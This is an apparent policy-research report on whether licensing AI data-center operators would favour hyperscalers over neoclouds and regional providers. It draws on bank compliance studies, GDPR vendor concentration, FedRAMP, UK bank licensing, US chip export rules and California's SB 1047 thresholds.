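The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), an association of state regulators, runs the survey behind these figures. CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report* describes a later study that used three years of answers from more than 1,000 banks. In that study the gap was narrower. Compliance made up nearly 10 percent of noninterest expenses at the smallest banks and just over 5 percent at the largest.

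From 2015 to 2024, small banks consistently attributed a larger share of their staff and consulting costs to compliance than large banks did. Siems (2025), in *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?*, compared the smallest and largest quarters of the banks that answered a survey each year. Depending on the year, the smallest banks attributed 11 to 15.5 percent of their staff costs to compliance, and the largest 5.6 to 9.6 percent. The smallest attributed 49 to 64 percent of their consulting costs to compliance, and the largest 19 to 30 percent, probably because small banks seldom hire consultants for anything else. Only legal costs showed no consistent difference.

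But in 2024 a bank needed only $922 million in assets to be in the largest quarter of this comparison, and JPMorgan Chase has several thousand times as much. These surveys compare small banks with slightly bigger ones. They are relevant to a regional provider competing with a mid-sized cloud company, but are of little use for judging CoreWeave's position against Amazon.

*Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, covers a wider range of company sizes and the rules most similar to customer identification for cloud companies. GAO estimated what 11 banks, with assets from less than $50 million to more than $100 billion, spent on these rules in 2018. It cautioned that 11 banks are too few to represent the industry.

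| Study and rules covered | Smallest banks | Largest banks in the study |
|---|---|---|
| St. Louis Fed, all rules, 2014 | 8.7% of noninterest expenses | 2.9% |
| St. Louis Fed, all rules, 2014–2016 | Nearly 10% | Just over 5% |
| GAO, money-laundering rules, 2018 | About 2% | About 0.6% |

Larger institutions did not spend less to check each new customer, however. The banks and credit unions GAO reviewed spent an average of $15 per new account. The largest bank spent the most, $44, while the two smallest credit unions spent $7 and $8. Spending differed partly because the institutions open different kinds of accounts. Staff needed about half an hour to check a person but more than an hour to check a business.

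Costs per customer were also similar under a rule that took effect in 2018 and required banks to identify the owners of companies that opened accounts. One small credit union opened a single company account that year and spent less than $100 implementing the rule. The largest bank opened more than 36,000 and spent $3.7 million, or about $100 per account. FinCEN has since relaxed the rule and proposed in November 2026 to make that relief permanent, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026).

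GAO's range of $5 to $44 per new account suggests that the Commerce Department's disputed $39 estimate was about right for ordinary cloud accounts, though GAO left out the cost of monitoring customers afterwards.

Small banks had a heavier burden mainly because of their other duties. All banks have to run a compliance program, with training and independent testing, and investigate suspicious activity. One small community bank filed two reports of suspected fraud in 2018, and each took about 80 hours and cost nearly $18,000. The two largest banks filed thousands of reports using monitoring software, and their average costs per report were about $500 and $1,300. A regional provider that had to investigate one suspicious training run a year would probably be in the small bank's position.

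### Whether those costs closed banks

The number of US commercial banks fell 27 percent, from 5,338 in 2015 to 3,914 in 2024. Bankers partly blame regulation. In a 2018 St. Louis Fed study, 85 percent said regulatory costs were important when they considered offers to buy their banks, Banking Exchange reported. Among the 268 banks that answered the CSBS (2025) survey, 12 percent had received and seriously considered an offer, twice the share of the year before. Their main reason was that they could not achieve economies of scale.

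But the same bankers ranked regulation only sixth among the external risks to their banks. They worried more about interest margins and attracting deposits, which also topped the list in CSBS's *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026). Small banks lend to different customers and have more overdue loans, so compliance may not explain their lower profits, and Siems does not claim that it does. Removing a regulation also helped to concentrate the industry. American banks have been merging since the 1980s, when states began to lift limits on where a bank could open branches.

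Compliance costs can also lead banks to drop customers. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) reports that 40 of 86 banks serving money transmitters (companies that send money for others) had closed at least one such account over money-laundering concerns between 2014 and 2016. Common reasons were that the transmitter had not supplied the information the bank needed and that the cost of compliance made the customer unprofitable.

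A company that resells cloud capacity is in a similar position, because its supplier may be held responsible for the reseller's customers without dealing with them directly. If a hyperscaler dropped its resellers to avoid that responsibility, small AI clouds that rent chips from it would lose access to them. A shared database could reduce the cost of keeping such customers. GAO later described proposals for "know-your-customer utilities," which would let several banks use the same documents about a money transmitter.

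### How websites reacted to the EU's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what companies may do with personal data. Enforcement began on May 25, 2018, with fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. It affected the many vendors that websites use to place ads, count visitors or load videos, because these vendors often receive data about the visitors.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018 to see how they responded to the law. They used a connection that appeared to be in France and recorded which vendors each site contacted. One week after enforcement began, the average site used about 12.5 vendors, down from 14.5. Three quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline, so the law is by far the most likely cause.

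Sites mostly kept the largest vendors. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, 98.9 percent kept Google's. An index of market concentration rose by 17 percent among all vendors and by 25 percent among advertising vendors. Without Google and Facebook, it would have fallen by 6 percent.

This shift came from customers' choices and did not require compliance costs to bankrupt any small vendor. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a website may prefer a large vendor because it offers a better product or seems less likely to cause legal trouble. They could largely rule out the explanation that visitors refused to share data with unfamiliar companies, because concentration rose by similar amounts on sites with and without tools for requesting consent.

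By the end of 2018, the average site was again using as many vendors as before, and overall concentration had returned to its earlier level. Advertising, which regulators had scrutinized most, was still 6.3 percent more concentrated.

Johnson and colleagues give two reasons for caution about this recovery. Websites had been adding vendors for years, so some of it would probably have happened anyway. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and sites may have concluded that they could safely return to their old practices. A law enforced from the start might have had a more lasting effect. The study counts only how many sites use each vendor, so it cannot show whether large vendors raised their prices or earned more.

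AI developers could not react as quickly as websites did. A website can remove a vendor by deleting some code, whereas OpenAI has contracts with CoreWeave that run for years. If a license made developers prefer hyperscalers, the change would appear slowly, as they signed new contracts, and would then be hard to reverse.

A license could also make size matter less to customers. In 2018, no regulator certified that advertising vendors obeyed the GDPR, so website owners worried about compliance had to guess which vendors were safe, and it was reasonable to pick a well-known one. If operators were licensed, developers would know that officials had approved a particular neocloud. That would reassure them less if they were also penalized whenever an operator broke the rules. Websites with only a few European visitors cut more vendors than those with many, and Johnson and colleagues suspect that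 this was because the fines depended on worldwide revenue, which left those sites with a lot to lose and little to gain.

### When official approval helps a newcomer

FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, may be the existing program most similar to an operator license. It applies a security standard to many of the same companies, and a company without approval generally cannot sell cloud services to federal agencies. An applicant has to document hundreds of security measures and pay an independent assessor, and the process has often taken more than a year. Congress's auditors reported in January 2024 that estimates of the cost ranged from about $300,000 to $3.7 million. The higher figure is 37 percent of annual revenue for a regional provider that takes in $10 million a year, but less than 0.4 percent for a neocloud that takes in $1 billion.

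For years, most applicants also needed a federal agency to sponsor them. Agencies had little reason to sponsor a newcomer whose service they couldn't yet use, but a hyperscaler with government contracts could ask an existing customer.

Once a small company has FedRAMP approval, other agencies can rely on the same security review, so the company doesn't have to start over with each one. Small software companies can also save work by running their products on an approved cloud, because they can count many of its protections as their own. But this gives them a reason to rent from Amazon or Microsoft, so FedRAMP may help newcomers in software while strengthening the largest cloud companies.

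In March 2025, the government announced FedRAMP 20x, a reform that replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks. Its first pilot also let companies apply without a sponsor. FedRAMP approved more than 100 services in the 2025 fiscal year, over twice as many as the year before. Most had applied under the old standard, so the increase shows that an agency can clear a queue much faster when it makes this a priority, even before new rules take effect.

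Britain's bank regulators made a similar change in 2013, after years in which very few new banks had opened. They began offering new banks a restricted license, which typically limited a bank to £50,000 in total deposits while it raised money and finished its systems. Monzo, an app-based bank, got a restricted license in 2016 and a full one in 2017. By late 2024 it had more than 10 million customers.

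The license probably helped Monzo win customers' trust, because it gave their savings the same deposit guarantee as savings at Barclays. However, Monzo also benefited from the spread of smartphones, and the British experience can only be used to compare an easier license with a harder one, not with no license at all.

An operator license could show customers something they find hard to check, such as whether a data center's staff can copy a model's weights, though it would not insure anyone's money. This would help a regional provider with no well-known customers the most. The restricted license would be harder to adapt, because a new bank can wait with a few employees and some unfinished software, whereas a neocloud that could switch on only a small part of its site would still owe interest on all of its chips.

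### Why mid-sized companies can have the heaviest burden

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, found that across the whole economy the compliance burden does not always fall as a company grows, although evidence from banks might suggest otherwise. They estimated how much of each company's wage bill went to compliance. To do this, they used government data on the wages that about 1.2 million American workplaces paid for each occupation between 2002 and 2014, and classified 19,636 work tasks by whether they involved complying with regulations.

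By the strictest definition, an average of 1.3 percent of companies' wage spending went to compliance. The share rose with the number of employees until about 500 and then declined. At that peak, it was 47 percent higher than at the smallest companies and 18 percent higher than at the largest, so the share at the largest companies was about 25 percent higher than at the smallest.

Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rising part of the curve largely to the many rules that exempt companies below a certain size. The falling part is consistent with fixed costs. Specialists' share of compliance spending was almost three times as high at companies with 5,000 employees as at those with 50. The researchers found no evidence that enforcement agencies caused the pattern by treating small and large companies differently.

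A hypothetical rule shows how the two causes work together. Suppose the rule costs $5 million a year to obey, regardless of a company's size, but exempts companies with less than $100 million in revenue. A company with $90 million in revenue pays nothing, one with $200 million pays 2.5 percent of its revenue, and one with $100 billion pays 0.005 percent.

The smallest banks bear the heaviest compliance burden for their size, partly because the rules don't exempt them. Even a credit union that opens fewer than 200 accounts a year must have an anti-money-laundering program. A data-center license without exemptions would probably burden regional providers in the same way. If it exempted them, the heaviest burden would fall on the smallest companies above the threshold, which might well be new neoclouds.

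CoreWeave had 881 employees at the end of 2024, not far above the peak. But it earned more than $2 million in revenue per employee, so the share of wages it spends on compliance matters less than it would for a shop or an insurance office. If it had 900 employees who cost $250,000 each, and it spent 2.7 percent of their pay on compliance, twice the national average, it would spend about $6 million a year. At the rate of the largest companies, it would spend about $5.1 million. Being mid-sized would therefore cost CoreWeave about $900,000 a year, or 0.05 percent of its 2024 revenue.

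The pattern held up well in other tests. In more than 14 million job advertisements, mid-sized companies asked for more compliance skills than small or large ones did, even for the same occupation. The pattern was also clear among companies with only one site, so it doesn't simply reflect the extra rules for companies that operate in several states. However, it was weaker in manufacturing and utilities than in retail and finance, and data centers may have more in common with the first two industries.

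The costs that Trebbi and colleagues left out matter more for data centers than the ones they measured. They did not measure the cost of structures such as reinforced walls, the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance program, or the investments that companies abandon because of regulatory risk. A secure building and a delayed opening could each cost a neocloud far more than its compliance staff. The study is good evidence that mid-sized companies can lose from rules that exempt small ones, but it cannot show how much a neocloud would lose.

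### How far these comparisons apply to AI data centers

The banking evidence applies best to regional providers under a broad customer-identification rule. A provider with $10 million in revenue and $9 million in operating costs would spend $180,000 a year on compliance if it spent the same 2 percent of operating costs as the smallest banks GAO examined. This falls between the $93,500 and $226,500 that the Commerce Department's and the i2Coalition's figures imply for a provider of that size. The estimates may agree partly by chance, since banks have duties that the draft cloud rule did not include. But their agreement makes an annual cost of 1 to 2 percent of revenue more believable than a negligible cost or the 47 percent that the most expensive bank reviews would imply.

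These figures are much less useful for neoclouds, because they have so few customers to check and their contracts are so large that market shares can change abruptly. In the GDPR study, each website's decision made almost no difference on its own, so the researchers could measure an average across thousands of them. If a license led Microsoft, CoreWeave's largest customer, to move its work to its own data centers, that decision would change the market more than all of CoreWeave's compliance costs, and averages from other industries can't predict what Microsoft would do.

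Delay is the hardest effect to estimate from these cases because the bank surveys and the economy-wide study measure what companies spend on staff and services, not what they lose while expensive equipment sits idle. A cloud company that waits a year for FedRAMP can still sell to everyone except the government, whereas a neocloud without an operator license could not sell frontier computing to anyone.

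Nuclear power offers a closer comparison. The reactor at the Seabrook nuclear plant was complete in 1986, but a dispute over plans for evacuating nearby residents helped delay its full operating license until 1990. The plant's main owner, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, had borrowed heavily to build it, and state law did not allow the company to charge customers for a plant that was not yet running. The company went bankrupt in 1988, and a larger utility, Northeast Utilities, later bought it.

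Seabrook had also gone far over budget. A regulator could decide on an AI data center much sooner, because a data center does not endanger people nearby the way a nuclear accident would. But a neocloud that had borrowed to build its only new site would face the same financial problem. Northeast Utilities, which also owned part of Seabrook, had other plants to earn money from while it waited.

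## Who gained from US export licenses for data centers

US export licensing is the closest real test of licensing data-center operators. Since November 2026, some data centers outside the United States have needed the US government's permission to serve certain customers, and American companies of any size have been able to get chips into five countries more easily than their foreign competitors. So far, only forecasts are available on whether the hyperscalers will gain more from this than American neoclouds.

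The comparison with a domestic safety license is imperfect. Export licenses exist to keep advanced American chips away from China and other adversaries, so officials care a great deal about where a company has its headquarters, while a safety regulator would care more about how well the company protects its site. Export rules also have little effect on American companies that run their chips in the United States. An operator abroad that breaks the rules risks losing its future supply of chips, whereas a domestic regulator could close the site.

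### The 2025 plan

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) analyzed the rule for the research firm SemiAnalysis in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*. The rule required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exemptions that depended on which of three groups the country was in.

The rule let companies from the United States and 18 close allies import chips freely within that group. It effectively banned exports to Macau and 23 countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. Every other country, from Singapore to Yemen, fell into a middle group. The rule assigned each company to the country of its ultimate parent, so the Swedish carmaker Volvo would have counted as Chinese because the Chinese company Geely owns most of it.

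A buyer had four main ways to get chips into a middle-group country:

| Route | Who could use it | Limit, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small purchase | Buyers in the country | About 1,700 per buyer each year |
| Country quota | Buyers without advance approval | 49,901 for the whole country, 2025–2027 |
| National validated end user | Companies from the allied or middle group | About 320,000 in one country, phased in |
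| Universal validated end user | Companies from the allied group | Percentages of the company's own computing |

A validated end user is a company that the US government has approved in advance, so its suppliers don't need a separate license for each shipment. The Commerce Department opened this program to data centers in October 2024, and the Diffusion Rule later divided it in two. National status covered a single country, and Patel and colleagues thought the country would probably have to sign an agreement with the United States first. Universal status covered the whole middle group of countries.

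A company with universal status had to keep at least 75 percent of its controlled computing power in allied countries. It could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country. An American company also had to keep at least 50 percent in the United States.

The Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy all had to approve each application for either status, and applicants had to meet 19 requirements. For example, they had to vet staff with access to their sites and show that they did not depend on advanced chips or important networking equipment from embargoed countries. The weights of the most capable models had to stay on machines that no other organization used. A company with universal status would have had to report its chip inventory every six months, and one with national status would also have had to give the US government a list of its customers.

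Patel and colleagues expected the hyperscalers to find the application process easy, but they also warned that coordinating four departments might make it slow.

### How the limits treated companies of different sizes

The 7 percent limit applied equally to every company with universal status, but it let bigger companies build bigger sites. A company with a million H100-equivalents could have put 70,000 in Malaysia, while one with 100,000 could have put only 7,000 there. A company would have needed about 714,000 H100-equivalents in total to build a 50,000-chip cluster in one middle-group country. A startup planning its first data center in Malaysia could not have used this route, because all its computing power would have been in one middle-group country.

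The limit was unlikely to matter much to the largest neoclouds. CoreWeave had roughly 250,000 chips at the end of 2024. Counting each chip as one H100, it could have put 17,500 in Malaysia and another 17,500 in Indonesia. At $30,000 per installed chip, each site would have cost about $525 million. A company that wanted to build more in one country could have applied for national status there.

Small buyers could also buy about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year, worth some $51 million once installed, just by notifying the Commerce Department. This would have loosened the rules in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, where buyers had previously needed a license for any quantity.

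The companies in between had the most difficulty. A regional provider in Malaysia that wanted 5,000 H100-equivalents in one year could not have bought them as a small purchase and would have had to go through the full approval process or draw on the country's quota, which other companies could exhaust first. Patel and colleagues calculated that a single cluster of about 13,000 newer Nvidia GB300 chips, an investment of roughly $1 billion, would use up a country's entire quota through 2027.

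Validated end users did not draw on the quota, so a hyperscaler with that status could have kept building after local companies had used the quota up. A government could double its country's quota to 99,802 by signing an agreement with the US on export controls and technology security. A regional provider's growth might therefore have depended on whether its government signed one.

This resembles the heavier burden on mid-sized companies that Trebbi and colleagues found across the US economy, but here the burden fell on those from the middle group. American and allied companies of the same size would have had little trouble as long as they built mostly at home.

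### The charge of regulatory capture

Patel and colleagues wrote that the rule "was effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google." They thought officials had designed it to favor those three over foreign cloud companies and neoclouds from the middle group. The location limits would hardly have restricted the hyperscalers, which were already building most of their data centers in the United States. Patel and colleagues expected total chip shipments to change little, but they expected many of the chips meant for foreign operators to go instead to the hyperscalers' overseas sites or back to the United States.

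Their own forecasts make the charge less convincing. They expected the largest neoclouds, including CoreWeave, Nebius and G42, to be unaffected, because these companies would keep expanding in allied countries and get licenses to build elsewhere. G42 is based in the United Arab Emirates, which was in the middle group, so they did not see even a foreign headquarters as an insurmountable problem for a large, well-connected company. They expected an American company, Oracle, to lose the most, because its planned capacity in Malaysia far exceeded the limits. Microsoft's plans there would have brought it close to the limits.

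In February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, publicly urged the Trump administration to loosen the rule's limits on American data centers in friendly countries. The charge could still be true, since a company can welcome restrictions on its competitors and object to those on itself. But the rule's national-security aim is enough to explain why officials would trust American companies more than foreign ones, whether or not the hyperscalers asked for that preference.

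Nobody can check who would have gained from the Diffusion Rule, because it was never enforced. As Morrison Foerster recounts, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and US allies. Companies were due to start complying that month. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirms the lack of enforcement in its November 2026 rule formally rescinding the Diffusion Rule. The Diffusion Rule is therefore evidence of how officials would design such a system and what analysts expected from it, but it provides no data on market shares.

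### The rule in force since November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security took the position in 2009, and repeated it in 2014, that renting out a chip's computing power did not count as exporting the chip, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia. The new rule restricts such rentals. It is meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing chip controls, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

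#### Licenses to serve certain customers

A supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to an overseas data center that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. TPP is a chip's advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. As in the 2025 plan, a company's nationality depends on its ultimate parent, so a customer like Volvo could count toward the total.

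The Bureau of Industry and Security adds up the computing power of data centers that work together as one system. Suppose a regional provider rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company at each of two sites. Each site is under the threshold on its own, but if the sites share work and copy data between them, the total is 1,000 and the provider is over it.

The rule is most like an operator license when a data center changes its customers. An operator that bought its chips legally and later starts renting a large amount of computing to a Chinese company must get a license, even though no chip crosses a border. The 90-day deadline for operators that were already renting to such companies falls on February 17, 2027. Officials decide applications case by case, which gives them wide discretion. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

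The threshold counts only the computing power that these customers receive, so large operators reach it more easily than small ones. An operator with 100,000 H100s crosses it when these customers use 0.8 percent of its chips. An operator with 1,000 crosses it only when they use 76 percent, and one with 700 can't cross it even if they use every chip.

The checks could still hurt small operators. Suppliers must investigate who will use the chips they sell, and may prefer buyers whose customers are easy to verify. Banks have dropped money transmitters for similar reasons. A server company that could sell every machine it makes to Amazon would have little reason to spend weeks investigating the customers of a small cloud in Thailand.

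#### Licenses for five countries

The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. The bureau considers these countries unusually likely routes for diverting chips. Exporters don't need this license if the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, but they must report the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

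This exclusion does not apply to the license for serving Chinese customers. Amazon can bring chips to Malaysia without a license, but it would need one to rent 1,000 H100s there to a Chinese AI developer, just as a Malaysian company would.

#### What the difference costs

US law generally requires an agency to study a rule's effect on small businesses only if the agency must propose the rule before issuing it, and export controls are exempt from that step. As a hypothetical example of the costs, suppose an American company and a Malaysian company each borrow $100 million at 10 percent interest for a building in Johor that will hold 10,000 chips. If the Malaysian company waits three months for its license, it pays $2.5 million in interest on an empty building and earns no rent. If the American company's reports take 20 hours a month at the bureau's rate for lawyers, they cost about $38,000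 a year.

Waiting for a domestic operator license would be more expensive than waiting for an export license if the chips were already installed. An export license delays delivery, so the Malaysian company might not have paid for most of its chips yet. It could still lose customers to the American company, which would open three months earlier.

#### Who wrote it

According to the bureau's announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual. The rule followed suspicions about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some of the chips may have ended up in China.

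The administration released the rule on November 16 and put it into effect three days later without asking for public comments, so neither the hyperscalers nor anyone else had a formal opportunity to shape it beforehand. Companies with access to officials could still have lobbied in private. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027. If the hyperscalers use their comments to defend the exclusion for American companies and oppose an equivalent for trusted foreign ones, the charge of regulatory capture will look stronger than it did in 2025.

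### An advantage of nationality or of size

Early reports on the rule mostly described it as a gain for the largest cloud companies. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, predicts a "two-tier operating environment" in Singapore, with strict licensing for local and other non-US operators and exemptions for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A Thai technology industry source quoted in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) also expects those three companies to face the least disruption. Thai operators could face slower purchases and closer scrutiny of their customers.

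But the exclusion has no minimum size. CoreWeave qualifies as much as Microsoft does, and so would an American startup with a single rack of chips. Nebius, which is based in Amsterdam and competes with CoreWeave for many of the same customers, does not qualify. Under the 2025 plan, Nebius would have been in the same group as CoreWeave because the Netherlands was one of the 18 close allies. The new rule treats Nebius like a Malaysian company when it wants to bring chips to Malaysia.

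Size does not help a company from a country that the rule targets. Alibaba is far bigger than CoreWeave, but Chinese companies are the main target. The Nation Thailand expects that Chinese cloud companies will find it harder to expand in Thailand with American chips and may turn to Chinese ones.

The hyperscalers could still gain more than American neoclouds for reasons outside the rule. A Bangkok company that wants reliable access to the newest chips may already keep its data with Amazon or Microsoft, and analysts cited by The Nation Thailand expect some customers to move to such platforms. A neocloud that has never operated in Thailand would need a site, local staff and customers before it could benefit from the licensing exemption.

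American neoclouds have an opportunity too, because the owners of 84 percent of Southeast Asia's data centers rent out space to other companies, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). If Chinese tenants left some of these data centers, an American neocloud could lease a finished building with an electricity connection and import its own chips without a license. That could be quicker than waiting for a grid connection in the United States.

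Both kinds of American company could gain from the rule. Suppose that US hyperscalers have 30 percent of the AI computing in a country, US neoclouds have 5 percent and everyone else has 65 percent. If the rule shifts 12 percentage points from everyone else to the hyperscalers and 8 to the neoclouds, the hyperscalers' share rises to 42 percent and the neoclouds' share more than doubles to 13 percent. The hyperscalers' gain would be entrenchment if it lasted, but the rule would also help their American challengers grow.

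Most of this advantage would disappear under a domestic license that ignored nationality. CoreWeave and Microsoft, both American, would need the same permission in Texas. The forecasts for Thailand and Singapore are therefore weak evidence that a domestic license would favor the hyperscalers, but stronger evidence that officials may use a license to favor companies they trust for reasons other than safety. A domestic law with a clause about foreign ownership could put Nebius at a similar disadvantage in the United States.

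### The operators with the most to lose

An operator's customers may matter more than its size or nationality. There are no public figures on how much of Southeast Asia's data-center capacity serves Chinese companies. The economist Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of the capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China through known owners and tenants. The figure would be 63 percent if every unknown tenant were Chinese. She puts the linked share at more than 45 percent in Malaysia and Thailand.

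Bridge and DayOne hold 35 percent of the combined capacity of the region's ten largest operators. Their links to China come largely through ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. Both are large, but Garcia Herrero considers operators with Chinese links the most exposed, because their main tenants now need licenses and the exclusion for American companies does not cover them.

American investors could also lose money. US private equity firms own four of the ten largest operators and are considering selling all four, but buyers may now offer less. An American owner gains little from the exclusion if it rents its building to a Chinese company. It could recover by finding an American tenant, and a hyperscaler or a US neocloud would then control the chips inside.

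The main problem for a regional provider with no Chinese customers is getting chips. The Nation Thailand reports that cloud services that don't use advanced AI chips should continue normally, so a small company that hosts websites would see little change. But a hosting company that had planned to start renting out Nvidia chips now needs a license that its American competitors don't.

### Lenders and governments

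Malaysia is probably the best place to look for early effects, because so much money was going into data centers there. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts the total since 2021 at nearly $100 billion. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that investors committed 123.5 billion ringgit to data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and describes investors and lenders reassessing the risk.

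On November 13, three days before the rule's release, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that bankers had halted about half of the financing deals for planned data centers in Malaysia. This supports the argument that licensing can hurt operators by deterring their lenders, even if officials never refuse a license. CoreWeave's lenders have faced nothing comparable in the United States.

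But the halted deals don't show how much a license requirement alone would worry lenders. Authorities were investigating chip smuggling at the time, which could have alarmed banks under any rules. Many of the projects also relied on Chinese tenants, and a bank would worry about losing that rent even if the operator were certain to get a license. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) adds that the industry already faced questions about its financing and returns.

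A fairer test would compare two new data centers in Malaysia of similar size with no Chinese customers, one for an American neocloud and the other for a Malaysian cloud company. If banks raised the Malaysian company's interest rate after the rule but not the American company's, the license would be the most likely reason. If both paid the same rate, lenders would probably be worried about Chinese demand instead.

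The rule was also unclear to some of those it affected. The day before it took effect, Malaysia's trade minister was still asking the United States to clarify the licensing requirements and how they applied to data centers that serve third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). He also told operators to comply. A hyperscaler with export lawyers in Washington could find out what the rule meant sooner than a regional provider waiting for its government's answer.

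Governments can also help their own companies get chips. Singapore's ministries said they were talking to affected firms and US officials, and looking for ways to give Singapore companies "trusted access." If the US agreed to approve a group of Singaporean operators in advance, much as it does with validated end users, small companies there could get chips nearly as easily as American ones, though companies in countries with less influence might not.

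Malaysia's government is considering a law to oversee how data centers operate and use advanced chips, according to *US Takes Aim at Southeast Asian Data Centers* (Park, 2026), a Korean news report. Such a law could provide better evidence of how operator licensing works than any export rule, depending on whether operators needed permission to open and whether foreign and local companies had the same duties.

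### How to tell who gained

By early December 2026, the rule had been in force for about two weeks, and existing services still had more than two months to get licenses. Garcia Herrero suggests watching early signs such as chip rental prices, Malaysia's server imports, cancelled leases and US approvals for Chinese tenants. The one that matters most for entrenchment is whether American hyperscalers take over the space that Chinese tenants leave.

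Comparing the largest cloud companies with American neoclouds would help show whether size or nationality mattered more. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google took nearly all of the empty space and CoreWeave and its American competitors took almost none, size would evidently matter even where the law doesn't distinguish by size. If the neoclouds expanded at least as quickly as the three largest companies, nationality would be the better explanation. Approval times for local operators would also be useful evidence. If officials approved large Malaysian companies in weeks but kept small ones waiting for months, the licensing process would favor large companies even if the rule's text did not.

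The rule may also change before it has much effect. The United States and China have a trade truce that ends on January 10, 2027, and Garcia Herrero expects their talks to affect data centers in Southeast Asia. The government abandoned the Diffusion Rule after only four months. A company that wins customers during a short restriction can keep them for years if they sign long contracts, but it might lose them once foreign operators can buy chips freely again.

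## Whether lighter duties for smaller operators would work

Lighter duties could probably spare most regional providers the cost of a data-center license with little loss of safety. Lighter duties would help neoclouds less, because an exemption generous enough to cover CoreWeave's 250,000 chips would also exempt sites where developers train the most capable models. Neoclouds would gain more from duties that depend on what a customer is doing, and from a license that covers a whole company instead of each building.

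The evidence consists mostly of draft rules and calculations. No country has imposed tiered obligations on AI data centers for long enough to show how they affect competition.

### What a threshold can measure

Tiered obligations are duties that grow with an operator's size or the risk of what it rents out. Legislators have at least five ways to decide where each tier begins.

| Measure | Companies it covers | Who can check it | How companies can evade it |
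|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at a site | Operators of large AI clusters, whatever the chips are doing | Inspectors, with help from chipmakers' sales records | Divide the chips among several sites |
| Electric power | Operators of any large data center, even one without AI chips | The electricity supplier, or inspectors if the site generates its own | Divide the site, or buy more efficient chips |
| Compute rented by one customer | Operators with very large customers | The operator, from its bills | The customer uses several names or several operators |
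| Operations in a training run | Developers of the largest models, and their operators | The developer, while the operator can estimate it | Report too low a figure, or divide the run |
| Operator's revenue | The richest companies, even those with few AI chips | Auditors and tax authorities | Put the data centers in a separate company |

What a threshold measures can matter more than where it is set. Suppose a regional provider has 300 H100s and enough ordinary servers to bring its site to 2 megawatts. A hyperscaler has a 40-megawatt site that only stores files, and a new neocloud has just installed 120,000 H100s but has no revenue yet. A one-megawatt threshold would cover all three companies. A threshold of $500 million in revenue would cover only the hyperscaler, and one of 100,000 H100s would cover only the neocloud.

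Revenue shows what a company can afford but is a poor measure of what its chips can do. A revenue threshold is also easy to bargain over. California's SB 53, a law on AI developers enacted in September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), imposes some duties only on "large" developers. An analysis by the California State Assembly reports that lawmakers raised the revenue threshold for that category from $100 million to $500 million in response to the bill's opponents.

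The amount of computing power a customer rents is probably the best trigger for identity checks, because the operator already has that figure. Egan and Heim suggest automatic warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. The operator would cut off any customer who reached the threshold without having passed the checks. Billed use overstates the size of the final training run because developers also run experiments, and total use can be two to four times what the final run needed. An operator would therefore check a few customers unnecessarily, which is a small burden.

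### California's cluster threshold

SB 1047, an earlier California bill, shows how a threshold for operators might work. The legislature passed it in August 2024 and the governor vetoed it a month later, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Most of its duties fell on AI developers, but one part applied to anyone who ran a "computing cluster." AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defines this as a set of machines with fast connections to each other that can train AI and theoretically perform at least 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

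An operator above the threshold had to write policies for checking customers, but had to apply them only when a customer used enough computing to train a model that the bill covered. For a new model, this meant more than 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million at market prices. The operator then had to record who the customer was, how it paid and why it wanted the computing, and judge whether it intended to train such a model. The operator also had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly. The bill required no license, but fines could reach $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for any later one, up to $10 million for related violations.

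This combination would have placed a fairly light burden on challengers. A neocloud that rented 100,000 chips to thousands of small customers would have had no customers to check, and one with a few giant customers would have had only a few.

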